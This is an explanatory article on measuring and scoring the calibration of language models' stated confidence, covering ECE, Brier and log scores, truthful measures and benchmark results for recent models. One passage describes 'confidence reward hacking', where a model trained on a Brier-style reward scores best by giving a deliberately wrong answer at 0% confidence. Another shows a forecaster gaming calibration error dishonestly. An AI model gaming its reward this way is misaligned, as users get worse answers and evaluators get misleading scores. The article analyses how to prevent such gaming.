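# Calibrating the confidence language models state, with and without known answers

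## What does it mean for a model's stated confidence to be calibrated?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70% of those days. The same idea applies to a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A user can ask the model for an answer and for a number giving how likely that answer is to be right, which is the model's stated confidence. Papers usually call this verbalised confidence. The name goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, in which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the language model GPT-3 to write a "verbalized probability" beside its answers to arithmetic problems.

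A model's stated confidence matters because users of a commercial chatbot usually see only its text. If answers stated with 90% confidence were right nine times in ten, a user would know when to check an answer.

### How researchers obtain the number

Researchers get a model to state its confidence by asking for it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted models for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 and with no other words. A short script reads the guess after one label and the number after another. Kim and Kang (2026) reused this prompt in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* and dropped replies that were missing either part. At OpenAI, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It comes with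 a similar prompt that asks for a percentage, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses an adaptation of that prompt.

There are many ways to ask a model for its confidence. The request for a number can come in a second turn, after the model has answered. For multiple-choice questions, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had models give a probability for every option, rescaled the probabilities if they did not add up to 1, and used the chosen option's probability as the confidence. These details can affect calibration. When Tian and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo for four guesses, each with a probability, instead of one guess, its calibration error on science exam questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065.

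The meaning of a stated confidence also depends on when the model writes it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence written before any reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the question, from confidence written after the answer, which estimates whether that particular answer is right. The standard format puts the number after the answer.

### Token probabilities and repeated samples

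Two other quantities also go by the name of confidence, and much of the research on calibration concerns them instead of stated numbers.

One is the token probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of these probabilities over an answer y to a question x is the probability of that exact string:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

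Long answers get small products, so researchers often take the geometric mean of the factors instead. A more serious problem is that this measures the probability of a particular wording rather than the claim it makes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. It might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability is divided among these strings although they make the same claim. This problem disappears in multiple-choice tests where the whole answer is a single letter. The token probability also depends heavily on the preceding text. Across five models and four sets of questions, Kim and Kang measured the token scores of the same answers in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

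The other quantity is self-consistency, the probability that a fresh sample from the same model gives the same answer. Wei and colleagues estimated it by putting each question to a model 100 times and recording how often the most frequent answer came up. Nakkiran and colleagues first used a second model to group the samples by meaning. Estimating self-consistency takes many runs per question, and it cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, because a model that always names the same wrong capital is perfectly self-consistent.

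These measures can disagree on the same questions. On SimpleQA, the answer frequencies of OpenAI's o1-preview roughly matched its accuracy, but its stated confidence was too high. On exam questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while the two errors were nearly equal in English. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied the internals of Google's Gemma 3 27B and found that its stated confidence, mostly collected as verbal classes, varied in ways that token probabilities did not explain. A result about token probabilities or repeated samples is therefore only tentative evidence about stated numbers until someone tests those numbers directly.

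### The definition

The usual formal statement comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who worked with image and document classifiers. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Lin and colleagues applied the calibration equation to a language model's own answers.

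Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so one wrong answer does not show that a stated 80% was miscalibrated. A model can also be calibrated without being accurate. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that is always right and always states 0% has a calibration error of 100%.

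Calibration also depends on which questions a model is asked. Michael and colleagues found models overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test and mostly underconfident on school science questions, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it names the questions. Corrections to stated confidence depend on the questions too. Researchers often adjust the stated numbers after training with a fitted function called a recalibration map. They fit it on a calibration set, a group of questions with known labels that they keep separate from the final test questions. Tian and colleagues, for instance, split their data into five parts, fitted a one-parameter correction on one part and scored it on the other four. Guo and colleagues state that this practice assumes both sets of questions come from the same distribution.

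### One hundred answers

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and writes a confidence beside each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
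| All | 100 | 65 | 65% | | 0.23 |

The figures are invented, but the clustering at high confidence is realistic. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5.

Mean confidence in the table is 88% and accuracy is 65%, so the model is overconfident by 23 percentage points. A reliability diagram shows where the model is overconfident by plotting accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would lie on the diagonal. Here all five points fall below it, and the point for the 90% answers is furthest below. Higher confidence did not always mean higher accuracy, since the 90% answers were right less often than the 80% answers.

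The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of answers in all. With each row of the table as its own bin, the sum is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.23. That equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy only because every row errs in the same direction. If some rows were underconfident, the errors would partly cancel in the overall difference but not in the ECE.

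Real data rarely fall into such neat rows, so researchers group confidence values into bins. Kim and Kang used ten bins of equal width. Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1.0, to separate claims of certainty from the rest. ECE can change with the choice of bins, which is one of its several known faults.

Small bins also call for some caution. A model whose 70% answers were right 70% of the time in the long run would still get five or fewer right out of ten in about 15% of such tests, so the first row is weak evidence of miscalibration. The 90% row is much stronger evidence, because if each of those answers had a 90% chance of being right, 24 or fewer out of 40 would be right in less than one in a million tests.

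### Calibration without discrimination

If we replace all 100 numbers with 65%, every answer falls into a single bin with 65% confidence and 65% accuracy, so the ECE is zero. The model is then perfectly calibrated on these questions by the definition, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to trust. Yona, Geva and Matias make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

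The constant lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes, so a constant scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table contains 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the original numbers score 1,347.5 out of 2,275, for an AUROC of 0.59. They are badly calibrated, but they carry slightly more information about individual answers than the perfectly calibrated constant does.

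A user who requires 90% accuracy could keep only the ten answers marked 100%, and would discard 56 of the 65 correct ones. Good calibration does not prevent this loss. Yona and colleagues simulated well-calibrated scores with an AUROC of 0.71, modelling them on confidence from repeated samples rather than on stated numbers. A user of those scores had to discard 52% of the correct answers to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5%.

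The reverse failure is also possible, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model keeps its AUROC if it inflates every confidence by the same amount. The inflation does change its calibration.

### Where the label comes from

Every calculation so far has depended on the column headed "Right", because calibration compares the confidence in each answer with a label for whether that answer is correct. A prompt can produce a confidence for almost any question, but the label is harder to get. It may be known, delayed, disputed, supplied by a fallible grader, or absent.

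The correct answer is known for arithmetic, for multiple-choice tests and for code that either passes its tests or fails them. Benchmark builders try to use only questions with known answers. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), includes only questions with an unambiguous and easily verifiable solution. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues kept a question only if two people had independently arrived at the same answer, and they still estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. These filters exclude contested questions, so good calibration on such a benchmark is not evidence of good calibration on contested questions.

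A label is delayed when the outcome is not yet known, as with the economic forecasts that Lin and colleagues mention. The definition of calibration still applies, but nobody can compute an ECE until the outcomes arrive. Occasionally a known probability can stand in for the outcome. In the LifeEval test, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American actuarial tables give that chance directly. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the real figure was 9.6%.

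Waiting does not resolve a disputed label, because competent people disagree about the answer. This happens with judgements, such as whether a remark is offensive, and sometimes with plain facts. For example, SimpleQA's checkers found reputable sources that gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Suppose that 60% of human judges answer yes to a question, and a model answers yes with 60% confidence. If the majority label counts as the truth, the model's answer is right, and a model that stated 60% on a hundred such questions would be badly underconfident, because all hundred answers would count as right. If the target is instead the annotator distribution, which is the share of judges who choose each answer, 60% is exactly the right confidence.

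Even when a question has a correct answer, the grader sometimes mislabels a response. Free-text answers rarely match a reference word for word, so researchers often use another language model to judge whether the two agree. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with their grader on only two. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade trivia questions because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human evaluator. The choice of a mechanical grading rule also affects the results. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient text-matching rule with exact match, measured accuracy fell by 0.106 on average, though the answers and stated confidence were unchanged, and models that already looked overconfident looked more so. Grading errors can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. A grader that accepted 7 of the 16 wrong answers in the 90% row of the table would lower the measured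 ECE from 0.23 to 0.16.

Finally, there may be no label. Often a fact exists but nobody checks the answer against it, as is presumably true of most answers in everyday use. Lin and colleagues point to open problems in science and mathematics, some of which are delayed cases, though no one can say in advance which. In these situations P(correct | confidence = c) still has a value, but no one can observe it directly. Long advice, summaries and essays are harder because many different replies may be acceptable. Until someone decides what "correct" means for them, this probability has no value to estimate.

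## Which scores measure calibration, and which reward honest reports?

For now, we assume that every answer has a correct label. A score for stated confidence can measure calibration, as ECE does, or it can reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. A score that does the first may not do the second. The constant 65% had an ECE of zero even though it left out all the model's information about individual answers.

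### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. That paper treats higher scores as better. Most recent work treats lower scores as better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, and the formulas here do the same.

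Some natural scores are not proper, such as the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A forecaster who believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so this score encourages exaggeration.

Squaring the difference removes the problem. The Brier score is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y the outcome. If the true probability is p, the expected score of one answer is

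p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on c, and the squared term is zero only when c = p, so the honest report is the unique minimum.

The log score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The slope of the expected penalty is (c − p) / (c(1 − c)), which is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above p, so the minimum is again at c = p.

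The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence, 0.98 at 99% and 1 at 100%. The log penalties for the same mistakes are 2.3, 4.6 and infinity. In the table of 100 answers, the model was wrong on one of the ten answers it marked 100%, and that single mistake makes its average log score infinite, whatever confidence it stated on the others. The infinite penalty has a rationale, since a forecaster who states 100% has ruled out being wrong. But language models often write 100% as another round number, so anyone who applies the log score to stated confidence has to cap the numbers first, which the Brier score doesn't require. The result then depends on the cap. Capping the table's numbers at 99% gives an average log score of 0.85, and a cap of 99.99% gives 0.89.

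### Splitting the Brier score

The same algebra splits the Brier score of a whole test. If we group the answers by stated confidence and write a_b for the accuracy of group b, then

Brier = Σ (n_b / N)(c_b − a_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) a_b(1 − a_b).

The first sum is the calibration term, which is ECE with the gaps squared. The second sum is what would remain if every stated confidence equalled the accuracy of its group.

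For the 100 answers, the calibration term is 0.058, of which the 90% row contributes 0.036. The remainder is 0.2175, so the total is 0.2755. The constant 65% gets a better score, 0.2275, because its calibration term is zero and its remainder is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The information in the original numbers lowers the remainder by only 0.01, while their miscalibration adds 0.058.

The Brier score therefore depends on more than calibration. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored models' stated confidence on four-choice questions and used a Brier score of 0.1875 as a baseline. That is the expected score of a model that guesses at random and honestly states 25%. A model that always states 65% and is right 65% of the time does worse than this baseline, although it is perfectly calibrated and right far more often, so a score above 0.1875 doesn't prove poor calibration.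 When a calibrated model states confidence p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% and is larger at 65% than at 25%.

A large remainder also has more than one possible cause. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that squared error cannot distinguish outcomes that are truly random from outcomes that only look random to a limited predictor. For factual questions, the second cause is the usual one, because the correct answer is fixed but the model cannot determine whether its own answer is right.

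### What ECE is good for, and where it fails

A separate measure of calibration is still useful because calibration lets a user take the numbers at face value. Gopalan and Hu prove that if a predictor is perfectly calibrated, a user who sees only its numbers can do no better, in any decision, than to act as if they were the true probabilities.

Suppose checking an answer carries a loss of 0.15 and relying on a wrong one carries a loss of 1. A user who trusts the stated numbers will check only answers below 85%. On the 100 answers, this user makes 30 checks and relies on 23 wrong answers, for an average loss of 0.275. Checking everything except the answers marked 100% would reduce the average loss to 0.145, so trusting the numbers adds 0.13 per answer. Across decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest such increase is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE.

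Those guarantees apply to the ECE we would measure with unlimited answers. The binned ECE that researchers compute from a finite test is less dependable. Suppose a model states 49% on half of its answers, all of them wrong, and 51% on the other half, all of them right. With ten bins of equal width, a boundary falls at 50% and the ECE is 0.49. With eleven, both groups fall into the middle bin and the ECE is zero. If the model had stated 50% every time, the ECE would be zero with any bins, so with ten bins, moving each stated confidence by one percentage point can raise the ECE from zero to 0.49. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version of this example, and *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) characterises all the discontinuities of this kind.

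The choice of bins can also change which model looks better. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers and saved versions throughout training. When they measured ECE with 2,000 bins instead of 5, the relation between calibration error and classification error reversed. They tested classifier probabilities rather than stated confidence, but the reversal comes from the arithmetic of binning, which applies to both.

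In the table of 100 answers, every row is overconfident, so merging rows leaves the ECE at 0.23. The choice of bins matters more when some groups are overconfident and others underconfident, because merging them lets their errors offset each other. Such a mix is likely once someone has corrected the overall bias. Models tend to state a few round numbers, so the same values recur often enough to treat each one as its own bin. This would not work for averages of several stated numbers.

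Small samples also inflate ECE, because it adds up absolute gaps and chance errors in different bins cannot cancel. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same 100 confidences as in the table would still have an average measured ECE of 0.047, since its accuracy in each row would differ a little from the stated confidence by chance. With 1,000 answers, the average would fall to about 0.015. An observed 0.23 is far above either figure, but a difference of 0.02 between two models tested on a few hundred questions could easily be noise. Using more bins makes the problem worse, as Lu and colleagues note, because the sampling error grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of bins to answers.

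### Distance from calibration and smooth measures

Błasiok and colleagues argue that these problems persist because nobody had said what calibration error ought to measure. Their proposal is the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated:

distance = min over calibrated g of the average of |c − g|.

In the example with 49% and 51%, changing every number to 50% makes them calibrated, so the distance is 0.01. In the table of 100 answers, the distance is 0.23, the same as the ECE. Any calibrated set of numbers must average 65% on these answers, and the stated numbers average 88%, so they must change by at least 0.23 on average. ECE is never smaller than the distance, but it can be much larger.

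The distance is hard to compute, so researchers use approximations. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding it exactly is NP-hard in general, which means no efficient method is known, and that the number of samples needed to estimate it grows with the number of possible inputs. Another difficulty is that the distance depends on the questions themselves, while most calibration measures use only the stated numbers and the labels.

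The smooth calibration error is one of them. ECE is the largest possible average of w(c)(y − c), where w is a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the stated confidence c. In the two-value example, the maximising weight is −1 at 49% and +1 at 51%. The smooth calibration error requires that w change no faster than c, so the weights at 49% and 51% can differ by at most 0.02, and the error falls from 0.49 to 0.005. Błasiok and colleagues prove that this measure is at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance and at most a fixed multiple of the distance, so it is zero only when the distance is zero. No measure computed only from the stated confidences and labels can guarantee a closer relation than this quadratic one.

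Smooth ECE has a similar name but is constructed differently. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average. At each confidence level they average the errors of nearby answers, giving the closest answers the most weight, and then compute ECE from the smoothed curve. The only free choice is the width of the average, which the method sets equal to the resulting smooth ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that binary search finds this value quickly, and that the method uses a reflected curve to reduce distortion near 0 and 1. The reflection matters for stated confidence because much of it is close to 100%.

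For researchers who prefer bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting binned ECE. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration.

None of these repairs makes a calibration measure sensitive to discrimination. The constant 65% forecast still scores zero on all of them, apart from the added bin width. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly criticizes the diagrams that accompany smooth ECE for leaving out sharpness, which is roughly how informative the predictions are. The omission made it hard to compare two recalibration methods for image classifiers.

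### When honesty raises the measured error

A calibration measure is truthful if forecasters who know the true probabilities get the lowest expected error by stating them. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) showed that the usual measures are far from truthful in sequential prediction, where a forecaster predicts one event at a time and sees each outcome before predicting the next. Their result covers ECE, the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration.

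Their proof uses a sequence of three-event blocks. In each block, the first event is a fair coin flip, coded 0 or 1, the second is always 0 and the third is always 1. An honest forecaster who knows this states 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of 1s among the coin flips differs from 50 by about four on average, so the honest forecaster's ECE averages about 0.013.

A dishonest forecaster can reduce the calibration error to exactly zero. If the coin flip comes up 1, the forecaster also states 50% for the second event, knowing that it will be 0. If the flip comes up 0, the forecaster states 50% for the third event instead, knowing that it will be 1. The 50% forecasts in each block then contain one success and one failure, so they are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167, because the forecaster has given 50% to an event whose outcome was already known.

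Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts by definition, but they do not approach zero for a calibrated forecaster. The best possible forecasts of a fair coin have a Brier score of 0.25, however long the sequence runs. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a compromise that averages the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the events. Because forecasters cannot predict which events will be included, they gain little from adjusting later forecasts to offset past luck, and honest forecasts come within a constant factor of the best achievable score.

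This trick does not work on an ordinary benchmark, because the model gets no labels between questions and so cannot adjust its later confidence to offset earlier errors. The result for sequential prediction therefore does not show that models can lower their ECE this way on a fixed test set, but it would apply to a model that learned the outcome of each forecast before making the next.

Fixed test sets have a simpler version of the problem. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that under every previously known calibration measure, replacing all of a forecaster's numbers with their average never raises the measured error and often lowers it. The perfectly calibrated model imagined above, with the table's 100 confidences, has an expected ECE of 0.047. If it said 88% every time, its expected ECE would fall to about 0.025, even though its confidences would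 no longer indicate which answers were more likely to be correct.

With thousands of answers and ten bins, this advantage becomes small, so it is no reason to distrust a large reported ECE. It matters more when developers use ECE to choose among well-calibrated options. On 200 questions, the prompt with the lowest ECE may just be the one that produces the least varied confidence numbers.

Hartline and colleagues also built a measure without this fault. It splits the answers into two bins at a random boundary, squares the difference between total confidence and total successes in each bin, adds the squares, divides by the square of the number of answers, and averages over all boundaries. Unlike ordinary binned scores, it does not divide by the size of each bin. Because the outcomes are independent, chance then adds the same expected amount however the answers are binned. A forecaster therefore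 gains nothing by moving answers between bins and can lower the expected score only by reducing bias, which is zero when reports are honest.

### Scoring an answer together with its confidence

Proper scoring rules assume that someone else has chosen the event. A language model chooses the event itself, because its confidence describes an answer that it has chosen. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and states 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead gives an absurd answer and states 0%, its Brier score is zero, the best possible score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

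A score that also counts correctness removes the incentive. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed one as a reward for training. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, it is

−y + (c − y)².

The expected value follows from the earlier formula for the Brier score:

−p + (c − p)² + p(1 − p) = (c − p)² − p².

For any given answer, the best confidence is c = p. The expected score is then −p², which is lowest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest confidence. In the example, the expected score is −0.36 for the 60% answer and 0 for the absurd answer.

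The same construction fails with the log score. The 60% answer would have an expected score of −0.60 + 0.67 = 0.07, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues attribute the failure to the log score's unbounded penalty and show that other bounded proper scores can work if correctness has enough weight.

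The weight matters for the Brier version too. If we multiply the squared error by k, an honest answer has an expected score of −p + kp(1 − p), where lower is better. For k = 2, this is positive whenever p is below one half, so an answer that is certain to be wrong, which scores 0, would again do better. Tan and colleagues prove that the score avoids this problem only for k up to 1. Their general test for proper scores of this kind is that a right answer must do at least as well as a wrong one when both are given the lowest confidence.

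The joint score only just passes, because at 0% confidence a right answer and a wrong one both score 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies this tie as a possible source of unstable training and tests alternatives, one of which reduces the weight k to one third. The tie does not affect the proof, but it means the score barely distinguishes between answers that are very unlikely to be right. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 improves the expected score by 0.01, compared with 0.17 for raising p from 0.8 to 0.9.

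Lu and colleagues reached the same formula in a different way. They found that even a truthful measure stops being truthful when applied to a classifier's confidence in its top choice, because the classifier can change which choice ranks first. Their correction adds a small penalty for wrong answers. With this correction, an honest report has an expected error of 1 − p² per answer, apart from a scaling factor, which is the joint score plus 1.

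All of this takes the label as given. If a fallible grader supplies the label, p becomes the probability that the grader accepts the answer. If a majority vote supplies it, p becomes the probability that the answer matches the majority.

### Which scores to report

The 100 answers show why one score is not enough. The table below compares the model's stated confidence with two replacements: 65% for every answer, and the accuracy of each row. The scores in the last column look somewhat better than they should, because the same answers are used to set the numbers and to score them.

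| Score | Stated numbers | Always 65% | Accuracy of each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2755 | 0.2275 | 0.2175 |
| Log score | infinite | 0.647 | 0.623 |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Joint score | −0.3745 | −0.4225 | −0.4325 |

ECE does not distinguish the last two columns, and AUROC does not measure calibration. The Brier score ranks the columns sensibly but does not show why one is better than another. The joint score adds nothing here because the answers are the same in every column. It is useful when a change to the model affects both the answers and the confidence.

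A reasonable minimum to report is the number of answers, accuracy, the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy, a calibration error (smooth ECE, or binned ECE with the bins stated), the Brier score and AUROC. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report most of these, with the Brier score as their main measure, and add smoothed reliability diagrams.

A Brier score is easiest to interpret next to the score the model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. Those scores are nearly equal, but constant confidence would have scored 0.143 for the model and 0.208 for the volunteer. The volunteer's stated confidence therefore improved on the constant by 0.103,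 and the model's by only 0.040.

Few developers publish any of these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration. Most of those benchmarks already supply a label for each answer, so developers would only need to record the model's confidence as well.

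## How well does stated confidence match accuracy in current models?

Recent models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, but the gap varies greatly between models and tasks. Nearly all the evidence comes from outside researchers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveys the technical reports of major model releases and finds that GPT-4's was the last to include calibration curves.

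### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ConfidenceBench, the source of the earlier comparison between a model and a human volunteer. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers keep private so that they stay out of training data. Fifty are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Fifty are calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong option. Another fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The last fifty are "unknowable" questions about facts very unlikely to be in a model's training data, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

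The researchers asked each model for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times. If a model refused, the researchers recorded a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have favored models that decline hard questions.

In the table, the column headed "Constant" gives the Brier score each model would get by stating its overall accuracy on every question.

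| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
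| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

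The bottom five models score worse than 0.1875, the baseline for honest random guessing. Comparing each model with its constant is fairer, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does badly on that comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat their constants, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly match theirs. Small differences around the 0.1875 baseline also mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 fall on opposite sides of it but differ by only 0.008, and another 200 questions could easily reverse their order.

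Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score. Claude beat its constant-confidence baseline by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so Claude's score depended more on its stated confidence and Gemini's more on its accuracy. Unlike most of the models, which were overconfident, Claude was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models and more reasoning effort both improve calibration. The evidence for this is mixed. The small GPT-5 Mini and Nano scored better than the full GPT-5 at low effort, and the gap between GPT-5's standard and high settings is smaller than the variation between runs.

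### Forecasts of real events

A model may do well on questions with known answers because it has memorised the answers. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, avoided this problem by using 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. All of the questions closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff of the five models tested. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, the version of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

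The ECE for GPT-5.2 is probably inflated. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", and the ECE compares the stated numbers with how often the outcome was "yes". GPT-5.2 stated more than 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", it was predicting "yes" almost every time and would have been right only about 40% of the time, the share of outcomes that were "yes". It was right 65.3% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and stated its confidence in that answer.

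It is safer to compare each model's mean confidence in its own answer with its accuracy. GPT-5.2 averaged 80.1% confidence and 65.3% accuracy, so it was overconfident by about 15 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 73.8% confidence and 69.3% accuracy, so it was overconfident by about 5 points. Claude's confidence was still closer to its accuracy, but a comparison of two models from different companies cannot show how extended reasoning affects calibration. Both companies have since replaced these models and the ones in ConfidenceBench.

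### Newer models

Little published evidence covers models released since September 2026. The main exception concerns GPT-6 Sol, which was available on ChatGPT's paid plans by 7 October, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Release Date, Models, and Pricing* (2026). In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had the model judge 9,852 texts for errors such as false claims, contradictions and ignored instructions. For each text, it gave a verdict and its own probability estimates, with no explanation.

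GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157. Its stated confidence was still somewhat informative, since the error rate was roughly three times higher on decisions below 90%. But a user who checked only the decisions below 90% would miss most of the errors. Liu and colleagues used one prompt design per task, so other designs might give different results.

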